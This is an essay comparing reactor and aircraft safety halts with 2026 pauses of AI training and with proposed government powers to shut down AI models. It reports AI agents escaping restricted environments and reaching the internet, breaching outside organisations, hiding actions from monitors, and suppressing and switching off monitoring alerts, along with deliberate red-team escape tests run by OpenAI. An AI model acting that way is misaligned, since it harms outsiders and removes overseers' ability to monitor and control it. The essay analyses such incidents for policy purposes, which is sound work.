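OpenAI immediately stopped its most capable models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before allowing that work to resume. It also paused *reinforcement learning* on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from a score. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, until 28 August, according to the company's later post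 *Path to Astra*. Smaller training runs continued.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was the attack, an observable failure. The second was a latent hazard, since early evidence suggested that Astra, a model not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability under OpenAI's own safety rules.

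OpenAI set itself stricter rules for resuming work. It isolated risky experiments more thoroughly and extended its automatic monitoring, which before July had not covered every training run with access to tools. Staff are supposed to pause an activity if it triggers the most serious alert and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Doubt is therefore a reason to stop, as it was in the 1979 order suspending the DC-10's certificate. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers.

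In September another research model got limited access to the internet because of a configuration error. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, this time for 11 days, and resumed on 1 October. It described the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings, and some reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these problems before resuming training. The search is the best evidence that the pause was worthwhile, because it found weaknesses well beyond the error that had prompted the pause. The NRC's 1979 check of reactor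 pipes had a similar result.

Outsiders could confirm very little of this. A pilot review earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but on 22 October they said they had not verified the fixes.

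Three days before it resumed training, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risks of a system. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run, and that these should ideally be as rigorous as a safety case. It called full safety cases an aspiration and doubted that safety cases for AI could yet match those for aircraft or reactors. OpenAI was still working on the framework for these documents, so it restarted training without a settled standard to meet.

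### A withheld release and Anthropic's own pause

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, confirmed that the company had held the model back and said it does this when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Because the public had never had the model, the decision was closer to the NRC's refusal to license new reactors after Three Mile Island than to an aircraft grounding or a reactor shutdown. Both decisions were less disruptive than a grounding or shutdown because no customer had to stop using anything.

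At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, the company said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, so Anthropic could stop the dangerous ones while other training continued. This halt was narrower than OpenAI's in September, and the approach works only if the company can tell which environments are dangerous.

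### The five questions

| | Commerce order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's August pause | OpenAI's September pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Latent hazard: a reported jailbreak | Attack on Hugging Face, plus Astra's possible hacking ability | A model reached the internet |
| Time taken | Ordered three days after release; both models off the same day | Risky research runs stopped at once; dates of the two-week pause not announced | Paused on about 20 September |
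| Proof | One known report, described to Anthropic only verbally | OpenAI's own records of the attack and early tests of Astra | OpenAI's own records |
| Pressure and response | Amazon's chief executive reportedly raised concerns; Anthropic objected but complied | OpenAI acted itself and accepted delays to its research | OpenAI acted itself |
| Return conditions | None at first, then a new classifier and promises of cooperation | Better isolation and monitoring, which OpenAI judged | Fixes for the flaws its agents found, which OpenAI judged |

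The company pauses were based on much better evidence than the government order. OpenAI had records of what its agents had done, and the agents had harmed other companies in July. But outsiders could verify the order much more easily, because every customer could see that Fable 5 was no longer available. Training happens inside a company's own data centres, so customers would not notice if it stopped or restarted. OpenAI's own statements were the main evidence that its pauses had happened, that they covered what it claimed, and that it had met its conditions for ending them.

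Competition also discourages such pauses, because every week of delay helps rivals. OpenAI deserves credit for accepting the delay, but it had an incentive to stop as little as possible and to restart soon.

### California goes to court

In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI. He sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it had tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards or monitoring. He called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The California Attorney General's Office said in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

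His complaint describes the attack as one of at least 80 security incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). He also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. If that is true, even a state with legal power to demand documents had learned little beyond what the company chose to publish.

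OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and commissioned an independent one. It also said Bonta was singling it out over a problem every major AI developer had found. That complaint is partly fair, given Anthropic's breaches, but other companies' failures would not excuse OpenAI's.

Bonta also cited OpenAI's report in early October, soon after it resumed training, that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This matters because better monitoring was one of OpenAI's main reasons for thinking it could safely continue.

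The suit relies on general state laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices because no law sets out when a developer must stop training. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. Such an order could impose training conditions that the company could not lift by itself, but a judge would first have to decide what safeguards are adequate. No court had tested the allegations when he filed.

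## Visible failures and hidden hazards compared as reasons to halt

An accident or malfunction prompted 10 of the 15 halts in the table below, and a latent hazard prompted the other 5. "First evidence" means the earliest sign of the problem that anyone in the industry is known to have had. The "decisive event" is the accident or discovery that led directly to the halt. Some records give only the month of an early warning, so several figures are approximate.

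| Halt | Trigger | Days from first evidence | Days from decisive event | Proof in hand | Who pressed for it | Length, and what ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reactors, 1979 | Latent: faulty pipe calculations | 162 | 5 | New figures for part of one plant | NRC staff | 10 to 23 weeks at four plants; reanalysis and repairs |
| Babcock & Wilcox reactors, 1979 | Three Mile Island accident | About 590 | 40 | Same design, similar incident in 1977 | NRC staff, nuclear critics | Up to two months; five set tasks |
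| Three Mile Island 1, 1979 | Same accident | Already off | Already off | Doubts about the owner | Residents, campaigners | Six years; hearings, repairs, a vote |
| DC-10, 1979 | Crash | About 170 | 12 | Cracks that inspectors had missed | Passengers' association, pilots, a judge | 37 days; finding that the design complied, inspections |
| Peach Bottom, 1987 | Latent: sleeping operators | About 650 | 7 | Confirmed accounts from the plant | An informant | 26 months; new managers, a completed plan |
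| Millstone 3, 1996 | Latent: plant did not match its records | 222 | 37 | Owner's review of a sister reactor | An engineer, a campaign group | Over two years; independent check, a vote |
| Davis-Besse, 2002 | Latent: probable cracks | About 460 | 87, from the planned order | Cracks at all six similar reactors | NRC reviewers | Two years; new reactor lid |
| Eight German reactors, 2011 | Fukushima accident | 4 | 4 | Nothing new about the plants | Protesters, voters | Permanent |
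| Hamaoka, 2011 | Fukushima, earthquake forecast | Unclear | 56 | 87 percent chance of a strong earthquake | Prime minister | Still shut |
| Japan's other reactors, 2011–12 | Fukushima | Up to 421 | Up to 421 | Nothing new about most plants | Governors, mayors | Years; new rules, local consent |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | Second crash | 135 | 3 | Similar flight paths | Foreign regulators | 616 days; new software, training |
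| 737 MAX 9, 2024 | Panel blew out | 1 | 1 | One failure, cause unknown | Airline stopped first | 20 days; inspections |
| MD-11, 2025 | Crash | 4 | 4 | One lost engine, cause unknown | Airline stopped first | No fixed end; approved inspection |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Latent: reported jailbreak | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | One report | Reportedly Amazon's chief executive | 18 days; new classifier, promises |
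| OpenAI's pauses, 2026 | Agents escaped their limits | Not disclosed | Stopped on discovery | Company records | OpenAI itself | About two weeks each; its own fixes |

### Do regulators wait for deaths?

Safety regulators have ordered halts when nobody had died, contrary to the common complaint that they act only after deaths. When the pipe-stress orders were issued in 1979, no pipe had broken and nobody had been hurt. Nobody had died at Peach Bottom or Millstone either, or when the panel came off the MAX 9. The FAA also grounded Boeing's 787 in 2013 after two battery fires that killed no one. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, told the U.S. House of Representatives that the grounding lasted several months.

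After the Lion Air crash killed 189 people, the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying, and its review board was mainly setting a deadline for the repair. The board considered the risk from MCAS three times between 28 November 2018 and 6 February 2019, with a Boeing safety engineer observing each meeting, according to the FAA's written answers to the House. On 13 February an FAA manager and Boeing's chief engineer for the MAX met to sign a schedule for the repair. Stephen Dickson, who later became FAA Administrator, said the December risk estimate was meant to decide how quickly to require a fix, FlightGlobal reported. The FAA completed another estimate on 12 March, two days after the second crash, and says this one supported the grounding.

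Davis-Besse is better evidence for the complaint. The NRC's draft shutdown order lists cracks at similar plants going back to November 2000. William Travers wrote in *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01* that he had told the commissioners on 21 November 2001 that the staff intended to issue the order. No one had been hurt when the staff dropped the order 13 days later, and the reactor kept running.

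Once a regulator accepted that it had a serious problem, it acted about as fast on hidden hazards as on crashes. The NRC took five days to order shutdowns over the pipe stress error and seven to order Peach Bottom shut, while the FAA took between one and 12 days to ground aircraft. The longer delays came before the regulator accepted the problem. According to the NRC's chronology, Stone & Webster told Beaver Valley's manager of a stress error on 2 October 1978, more than five months before the shutdown orders. Continental found a cracked DC-10 about five months before the DC-10 grounding.

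All the aircraft groundings in the table followed a failure in service, and all the halts over latent physical defects were at reactors. One reason is that aircraft make millions of flights and have many small failures that regulators can learn from. Reactor accidents are too rare and too damaging for that, so the NRC has to rely more on calculation. The selection of cases also exaggerates the difference, because the FAA often orders repairs for defects that have hurt nobody, but those orders rarely become famous.

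### What made a hidden hazard actionable

A written limit can make it easier for an official to order a halt, but agencies do not always act when one is exceeded. In 1979, the new pipe stresses exceeded the engineering code, so the NRC did not have to argue about how dangerous they were. The FAA also had a written guideline, of one death per 10 million flight hours, but it did not ground the MAX after Lion Air even though its estimate for the plane was more than twice that, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. The NRC likewise did not shut down Davis-Besse when the estimated risk exceeded what it normally accepted.

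A plant whose pipes failed the code no longer met the terms of its NRC license, but exceeding a risk guideline did not oblige anyone to order a halt. Missing the date by which the NRC had asked reactor owners to inspect for cracks did not oblige anyone to do so either. Brian Sheron of the NRC told the Ohio public broadcaster Ideastream (2002) that the date was never a regulatory requirement. The Transportation Department's inspector general later asked the FAA to document how it decides on groundings and to check whether its numerical guidelines still suit its needs. The FAA agreed, HSToday reported.

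A calculation that others could repeat was more persuasive. The NRC told Congress that it had been preparing standard test problems for pipe-stress programs since 1974, and that Brookhaven National Laboratory had published five with solutions by the end of 1977. Once engineers had spotted the signed addition, Stone & Webster could redo the calculations without it.

Nobody could check the FAA's estimate for the MAX in the same way, because it depended on a guess that one crew in 100 would fail to cope. The FAA later declined to discuss that estimate with the National Academies panel reviewing its method, according to The Columbian. The NRC did not analyse the uncertainty in its figure for Davis-Besse, and the GAO's consultants thought this uncertainty would have been large enough to make the figure questionable. NIRS (2002), an anti-nuclear group, argued that the range of possible risk included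 levels at which the NRC's own procedures did not allow the activity.

The prospect of a decisive inspection made halts shorter, but the Davis-Besse case suggests it did not make them more likely. An inspection would have shown whether the reactor's nozzles were cracked, and by late autumn 2001 only Davis-Besse and one other plant had not inspected theirs. NRC staff told the owner it could avoid an order by shutting down voluntarily by 31 December. The nozzles could not be inspected while the reactor was running, so the owner's reluctance to stop also delayed the evidence.

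The case for shutting down Peach Bottom rested on witnesses alone, with no disputed calculation and nothing to inspect. As in the pipe case, officials asked whether they still had good reason to believe the plant was safe. At Davis-Besse, the discussion turned to whether an accident was likely before mid-February. Steve Long, an NRC analyst who took part, recalled that everyone thought a nozzle was unlikely to blow out by then, but he did not accept that this meant there was no significant safety concern. Officials who ask whether they have good reason to believe a machine is safe will halt it more often than those who ask whether an accident is likely, because they treat missing evidence as a reason to halt.

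### A rule for deciding when to halt

The costs of both choices can be compared directly. A halt is worthwhile when the expected harm of continuing until more is known exceeds the cost of stopping:

**p × H > C × D**

- **p** is the chance of an accident between now and the day when a repair or decisive evidence should arrive.
- **H** is the harm the accident would do, with a money value for each life.
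- **C** is the cost of each day stopped, including any harm from whatever replaces the machine.
- **D** is the number of days the halt would last.

This is an economist's test and not a legal one. The NRC may not count costs when adequate protection is at stake.

The FAA's estimate after Lion Air and the DC-10's losses provide enough figures to try it on the MAX in December 2018, with these assumptions:

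- **Crash rate.** The FAA's forecast amounts to one crash in about 17 million flights, if each aircraft makes five flights a day.
- **Waiting time.** Boeing was working towards 12 April 2019 for its new software, according to Insurance Journal. That was 130 days after the FAA completed its estimate. An average of about 350 aircraft would have been flying.
- **Harm.** The forecast implies about 188 deaths per crash. At $10 million a life, somewhat more than the $7.9 million in the German study of coal pollution, H is about $1.9 billion.
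- **Cost.** The DC-10 grounding cost airlines $5 million a day, according to Time. Spread over the 270 grounded aircraft, that is $18,500 each. Prices were roughly 3.5 times higher by 2018, so grounding 350 aircraft would cost about $23 million a day.
- **Length.** The halt would have ended when the software was ready.

The chance of a crash in those 130 days comes to about 1 in 75, and the expected harm comes to $25 million. The halt would have cost $3 billion, so on these figures the FAA was right to let the aircraft fly.

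This cost estimate is probably much too high, though. The grounded DC-10s had carried 60,000 passengers a day, so $5 million a day is about $83 a passenger, which looks like the price of a ticket. An airline that cancels a flight saves the fuel, and another airline may sell the passenger a seat. If only a tenth of the sum was a real loss, grounding the MAX would have cost $2.3 million a day, or $300 million in all, which is still 12 times the expected harm.

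A longer wait would not change the answer, because it would raise both sides equally. It is enough to compare one day of flying with one day of halt. The weakest assumption is the share of crews who would fail, and changing it by factors of ten gives this:

| Crews who fail | Expected harm per day of flying | Halt if a day costs $2.3 million? | Halt if a day costs $23 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
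| 1 in 1,000 | $0.02 million | No | No |
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's guess) | $0.2 million | No | No |
| 1 in 10 | $1.9 million | Nearly | No |
| All | $19 million | Yes | Nearly |

Uncertainty also raises the expected harm. If the FAA had thought the first three rows equally likely, the average failure rate would have been 3.7 in 100, almost four times its best guess, and the expected harm about $0.7 million a day. The average is so high because the highest rate raises it far more than the lowest rate reduces it. An official who uses only the best guess will therefore understate the danger, and will understate it more as uncertainty grows.

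Even if the FAA's guess was off by a factor of ten, however, the expected loss of life does not quite justify a grounding. The case for grounding the MAX after Lion Air requires assuming that many more crews might fail, or counting other losses. Both are reasonable, given how little evidence the FAA had for its guess. A second crash would probably have forced a grounding, and Boeing later estimated that the actual grounding cost $18.6 billion. Adding that to H makes the expected harm about $21 million a day if one crew in 10 fails. But this estimate is too high, because a grounding in December would probably have uncovered the same additional faults and also lasted many months.

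For much less money, the FAA could also have put ordinary airline crews in a simulator with a false sensor reading and counted how many recovered. If half the crews had failed, the expected harm would have been nearly $10 million a day, and the agency would have had real evidence for a grounding before Christmas.

By the day of the second crash, the MAX had had about two fatal crashes per million flights, according to industry officials cited by Dow Jones, compared with one per 10 million for the previous model. At that rate, the expected harm from flying the same 350 aircraft was about $7 million a day. That justifies a halt at the lower cost but not at the higher one.

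The comparison is easier when a short halt can remove a long-lasting risk. Inspecting a MAX 9 took hours, so D was small in principle. An aircraft with missing bolts could have flown for years, so even a modest chance of finding more such aircraft justified stopping the fleet.

### Who pays for false and missed halts

A halt causes immediate losses, and the people who bear them know it. *DC 10 ban may be lifted today* (The Press, 1979) reported that Air New Zealand had lost $7.5 million by 10 July 1979 and expected a backlog of 2,000 passengers by the end of that week. New Zealand's aviation minister put the final direct cost at $8.8 million, according to *Grounding of DC10s cost $8.8M* (The Press, 1979). Ideastream (2002) reported that permanently closing the Davis-Besse nuclear plant would have eliminated more than 700 well-paid jobs in the area. Airlines, utilities and their workers can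 all contact an official or a member of Congress.

A failure to order a halt endangers people who usually do not know they are at risk. In December 2018, no one could have named the passengers who would board Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. A serious radioactive release at Davis-Besse could have affected people as far away as Toledo and Cleveland, but each of them faced only a small risk and had little reason to campaign about it.

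Regulators can rarely prove afterwards that the expense of a halt was necessary, because a false halt and a justified one both leave an idle machine and no accident. Failing to halt a dangerous machine usually looks like a good decision, because most such machines run for a few more weeks without an accident. The mistake becomes visible only if an accident happens or, as at Davis-Besse, if someone inspects the inside of the machine.

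Before an accident, a regulator who cares about criticism therefore has good reason to wait. After one, waiting is riskier for the regulator, because people would blame another crash on an official who had not acted. The FAA took 135 days to ground the MAX after its first crash, but after later accidents it grounded the MAX 9 in one day and the MD-11 in four. It did not know the cause in either later case, so better evidence does not explain the faster response.

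Economists have found a similar asymmetry in drug regulation, but with the opposite effect. Patients injured by an approved drug can be identified, while most of those who die waiting for a drug cannot, so officials tend to be too cautious about approving new ones. Refusing a drug maintains the status quo, whereas the status quo for a reactor or aircraft already in service is to let it run.

The Davis-Besse decision shows how such a bias might work inside an agency. Long wrote that when a manager asked for a show of hands on the order, the managers present opposed it and the technical reviewers supported it. Sheron denied that management had overridden its engineers. The inspector general thought worry about the owner's costs had influenced the decision, and managers are more likely than reviewers to hear about those costs. But managers also have to defend an order at a hearing, which is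 a legitimate reason to want stronger evidence.

Some news reports claimed that FAA managers had similarly overruled engineers who wanted the MAX grounded after the second crash. According to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*, the Transportation Department's review did not support this claim and found that the agency had waited for more detailed data. AVweb also reported that early information about the aircraft's configuration had suggested to officials that MCAS might not be involved. Evidently, a regulator can wait too long even when no one suppresses a warning.

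Collins told the House that FAA managers had come to put manufacturers' costs and schedules ahead of the agency's own rules. His best example was the 787, where managers had rejected a specialist's proposal to require a steel enclosure around the battery. Boeing later had to add one before the FAA would lift the grounding. Collins had lost some of these disputes himself, which may have biased him, but the enclosure is strong evidence for his account.

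One proposed remedy is the *precautionary principle*, which holds that a serious possible harm justifies action before anyone has proved it will happen. The principle corrects for the tendency to wait, but taken literally it would stop everything. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) recommends that the FAA take better account of uncertainty in its decisions, but the National Academies also point out that "the only absolutely safe aircraft is one that is out of service".

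Stopping can also kill people. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi presented their estimate of the deaths from Japan's higher electricity prices as a warning about the precautionary principle. Supporters of the principle can rightly reply that precaution should apply to those deaths too, but then the principle can't settle whether to halt, and someone has to compare the two risks. Precaution is a more persuasive reason for a brief stop that will produce an answer than for a long one that replaces a rare danger with a steady one.

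### Why some halts lasted weeks and others years

Whether a halt follows a visible failure or a hidden hazard does not predict how long it will last. Maine Yankee and Peach Bottom were both shut over hidden hazards, but Maine Yankee was running again in ten weeks, while Peach Bottom took more than two years. Visible failures led to both MAX groundings, but the MAX 9 grounding lasted 20 days and the original MAX grounding lasted 616.

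The length of a halt depended more on what had to be fixed than on whether the hazard was visible. Faults that inspectors could check one aircraft at a time, as on the MAX 9, took the least time to resolve. The original MAX had to be redesigned, and the FAA and outside reviewers identified seven safety issues that had contributed to its two crashes. Doubts about a company's management took more than two years to settle at Peach Bottom, Millstone and Three Mile Island.

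Halts also grew longer when the search found something new, as at Surry 1 and on the MAX. These delays were often worthwhile, but they make the length of a halt very hard to forecast.

The number of people and bodies that could block a restart also mattered. One NRC official could clear most of the Babcock & Wilcox reactors to restart, but Three Mile Island 1, which had the same design, could also be blocked by a licensing board, the commissioners or the courts. Restarts in Japan could similarly be refused at several stages.

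Clear restart conditions helped the owners of the five reactors shut in March 1979, who knew from the first day which calculations to redo. Hamaoka's owner received one condition at first, but a much stricter one later replaced it. The owners of Germany's eight oldest reactors never received any restart conditions.

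## What carries over to halting AI, and what does not

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the US government be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous AI model, much as the FAA can ground an aircraft. In November a panel in California recommended letting state officials order immediate shutdowns. The European Commission can already have models withdrawn under the EU's AI Act.

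### Three powers to halt a model

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that qualified outsiders test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The government could act if a model posed an unacceptable risk in one of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could worsen the other three.

Anthropic (2026) published a fuller framework alongside the essay. A government agency would look for four violations:

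1. The developer has not completed and published the required safety reports and evaluations.
2. The outside evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer or the evaluator found that a model in use poses a significant risk of catastrophe, even with its safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation, or, "in extreme cases", limits on models already in use. Anthropic also lists optional checks on this power. One would make the agency sue for each remedy, with temporary measures available if a catastrophe looks imminent. Another would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

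That second check would make the agency much weaker than the FAA or the NRC. Langhorne Bond grounded the DC-10 because of his own agency's doubts about the design, and Victor Stello shut Peach Bottom because he no longer trusted its owner. Neither could have done so under this rule. But the first three violations do not require the agency to show that a model is dangerous, so it could act against a developer that had skipped its evaluation.

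Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the California report in September through *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), after AI agents bypassed companies' security controls. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the report's recommendations include emergency shutdown orders. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that officials would issue these orders when a company refuses to contain a system itself.

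UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a news agency's summary, describes the test for a shutdown order as "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. An order would be binding immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger passed.

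If that summary is accurate, California would need stronger evidence to halt a model than the NRC needs to shut a reactor. The NRC's standard is roughly the probable cause that police need for an arrest. The rule for ending a halt also has a gap, because switching a model off removes the imminent danger even if nobody has repaired anything. A developer could therefore argue for restarting it the next day. The NRC's March 1979 orders avoided this problem by stating which pipes the owners had to reanalyse.

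Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission may "request" that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Unlike the Japanese prime minister's request to the owner of Hamaoka, this request has legal force. A provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

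The Commission must consider withdrawal "necessary and appropriate". Under the same article, it can demand that a provider reduce a risk only after an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article does not attach that condition to withdrawal, even though withdrawal is the harsher measure. Judges would probably still expect the Commission to show that a milder measure would not be enough.

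| | Anthropic's proposal | California report | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposal to legislators | Recommendation to legislators | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Trigger | One of four violations | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | Breach of a provider's duties, or a risk across the EU |
| Proof | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant risk | "Compelling evidence" | "Necessary and appropriate" |
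| Speed | A lawsuit in one version, with temporary measures for emergencies | Immediate | No emergency timetable; the Commission may hold talks first |
| Review | Expedited, by a court | By a court, while the order stays in force unless a judge suspends it | By the EU's courts, with no automatic suspension |
| Return conditions | Correction of the violation, for the ban on new models | The imminent danger has passed | None listed; the Commission can make a provider's promises binding |

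California had considered a similar measure in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to have a way of shutting a model down before they began training it. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described his September order as reviving parts of that bill. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in the United States up to June 2026, the strictest AI bills failed while those close to companies' existing practice became law. That record suggests that California's shutdown power could still fail, although the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, supports it.

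### What could trigger a halt

For an AI model, an observable failure would be an incident such as the July attack on Hugging Face. Legislators have begun to define which incidents count. The July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Anthropic proposes a similar list but counts loss of control only if it kills or injures someone.

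Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so under Anthropic's definition it would count only if it fitted another category, such as deception. Under the bill, the loss of control would be enough. The bill's definition is better. The FAA was right to ground the 737 MAX 9 the day after a panel blew out of one in 2024, even though nobody had died, rather than wait for a worse accident.

These definitions govern what a company must report rather than what an official may halt, but officials can't act on an incident they haven't heard about. According to the text CounselStack reproduces, California law gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. In 1979, the FAA grounded every DC-10 less than 15 days after the Chicago crash. The November report proposes cutting the normal 15-day limit to 48 hours.

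A *capability test* could reveal a latent hazard by checking whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. The nearest precedent is the 1979 pipe calculations, which showed stresses above a limit that engineers had already agreed on. But a dangerous ability adds little risk if safeguards block it reliably or if other available models have it too. Officials seem not to have checked whether other models had the same ability before the June order against Anthropic.

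It is easier to establish that a company has breached a safety commitment than to estimate the chance of an accident. The NRC kept the reactors at Millstone shut because the plant did not match its owner's safety documents, and it did not need such an estimate first. AI developers also publish documents describing how they will test and protect their models. Anthropic's framework would require them to follow those documents, but a breach is not among the four violations that could lead to a ban.

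This trigger calls for care because many of the mismatches at Millstone were only paperwork errors, and because a developer that can lose its business for breaking a promise will make vaguer promises. A regulator could reduce both problems by setting the minimum content of the documents and halting a model only over breaches that weaken a safeguard.

### Why Amodei and others look to aviation

Amodei compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs because all are essential to the economy but "capable of killing large numbers of people if designed or operated poorly". He says Anthropic previously asked only for transparency because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and a law written too early might have targeted the wrong ones. He thinks the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, has made the form of the risk clear for cyberattacks, and that biological risks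 may soon follow.

The newsletter Regroup Playbook prefers aviation to nuclear power as a model for a different reason. Governments restricted access to nuclear technology from the start, and inspectors can count its scarce materials and large plants. AI, like aviation, is already part of daily life, and software is easy to copy. The newsletter also praises aviation's reporting system, in which pilots and airlines disclose near misses without fear that their reports will be used against them in court.

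That system would be particularly useful for finding latent hazards, because no one can act on them until someone reports them. California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows why it would be hard to copy. The state's attorney general cited the company's own report that its agents could switch off monitoring, which gives other developers a reason to publish less. Giving up such lawsuits to encourage candour would be a serious loss, though, when a developer has harmed outsiders. Requiring developers to report to a regulator would be better, because they could not then protect themselves by keeping quiet.

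Amodei does not expect the comparison with aviation to hold indefinitely. He writes that the most powerful systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" and would then need stricter rules than the ones he proposes now.

### Objections to the comparison

Critics can point out that the FAA has agreed engineering standards and decades of accident statistics, and that AI regulators have neither. OpenAI published a proposal a week before Anthropic's, with an evaluator that could not block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal and found that most of what it needed did not yet exist, including definitions of its thresholds and institutions to do the assessing. Anthropic also concedes that there is no mature field of independent evaluators.

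Amodei's own experience supports the critics. He writes that a company given a fixed list of safety requirements is very likely to spend 95 percent of its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter little, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. He says Anthropic has seen this several times in its voluntary policies.

But regulators halted reactors and aircraft without complete standards. US law has never defined "adequate protection" numerically. In 1979 the NRC shut five plants because of the method used to add earthquake loads, on which federal regulators had taken no position before 1972. Deciding when a machine may start again is much harder without an agreed standard. TMI-1, the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, stayed shut for six years partly because nobody could measure whether its managers had become trustworthy.

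The lack of statistics is a more lasting problem. Anyone could estimate the 737 MAX's crash rate by dividing its crashes by an estimate of its flights. California's lawsuit cites at least 80 security incidents at OpenAI, but without knowing how many times the company ran its agents, nobody outside it can tell whether the rate is high or rising. A law that requires companies to report incidents should also require them to report how much they use their agents.

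Another objection is that officials or large companies would misuse the power. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, said Amodei's plan had the "foul taste of a market leader that wants to freeze the market" (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block*, 2026). The plan would cover only companies that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. This partly addresses his objection because most new competitors would be exempt, but so would a small company with a dangerous model.

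A more serious danger is that a government will order a halt to punish a company it dislikes, and the June order raised that suspicion. Anthropic's proposed safeguards include equal treatment of models with equal capabilities and a fast appeal to a court. The reactor cases suggest that the government should also publish its reasons. In 1979 the NRC shut one plant that had used the faulty calculations extensively and let another keep running. Because the reasons were on record, a commissioner could challenge the staff about the difference at a public meeting. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic gave no reasons that anyone could compare with another case.

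The last objection is that foreign rivals would keep developing AI. When the FAA grounds a type of aircraft, foreign airlines gain little from continuing to fly it, and most stop too. With AI, a country that halts its own developers may fall behind others in military and economic power. In response, Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies share safety rules and advanced chips, and deny the chips to everyone else. He hopes other countries will eventually join to get the benefits, but he does not claim that all will.

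This objection is weaker for short halts than for long ones. Suppose a country's developers are six months ahead of their nearest foreign rival. An 11-day pause like OpenAI's in September would use up about 6 percent of that lead, while a 26-month halt like Peach Bottom's would last more than four times as long as the lead. Competition therefore gives little reason to reject short halts, but it is a strong reason to decide early what conditions would end a halt. It also matters less when a government halts only public use of a model, because the developer can keep working on the next one.

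### Copied and openly released weights

The FAA knew in 2025 that its MD-11 and DC-10 directives covered 167 aircraft on the US register. A developer that runs a model only on its own servers, or on those of a few cloud companies, can stop it as completely as the FAA could ground those aircraft. But once the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can keep a copy, and no register lists who has one.

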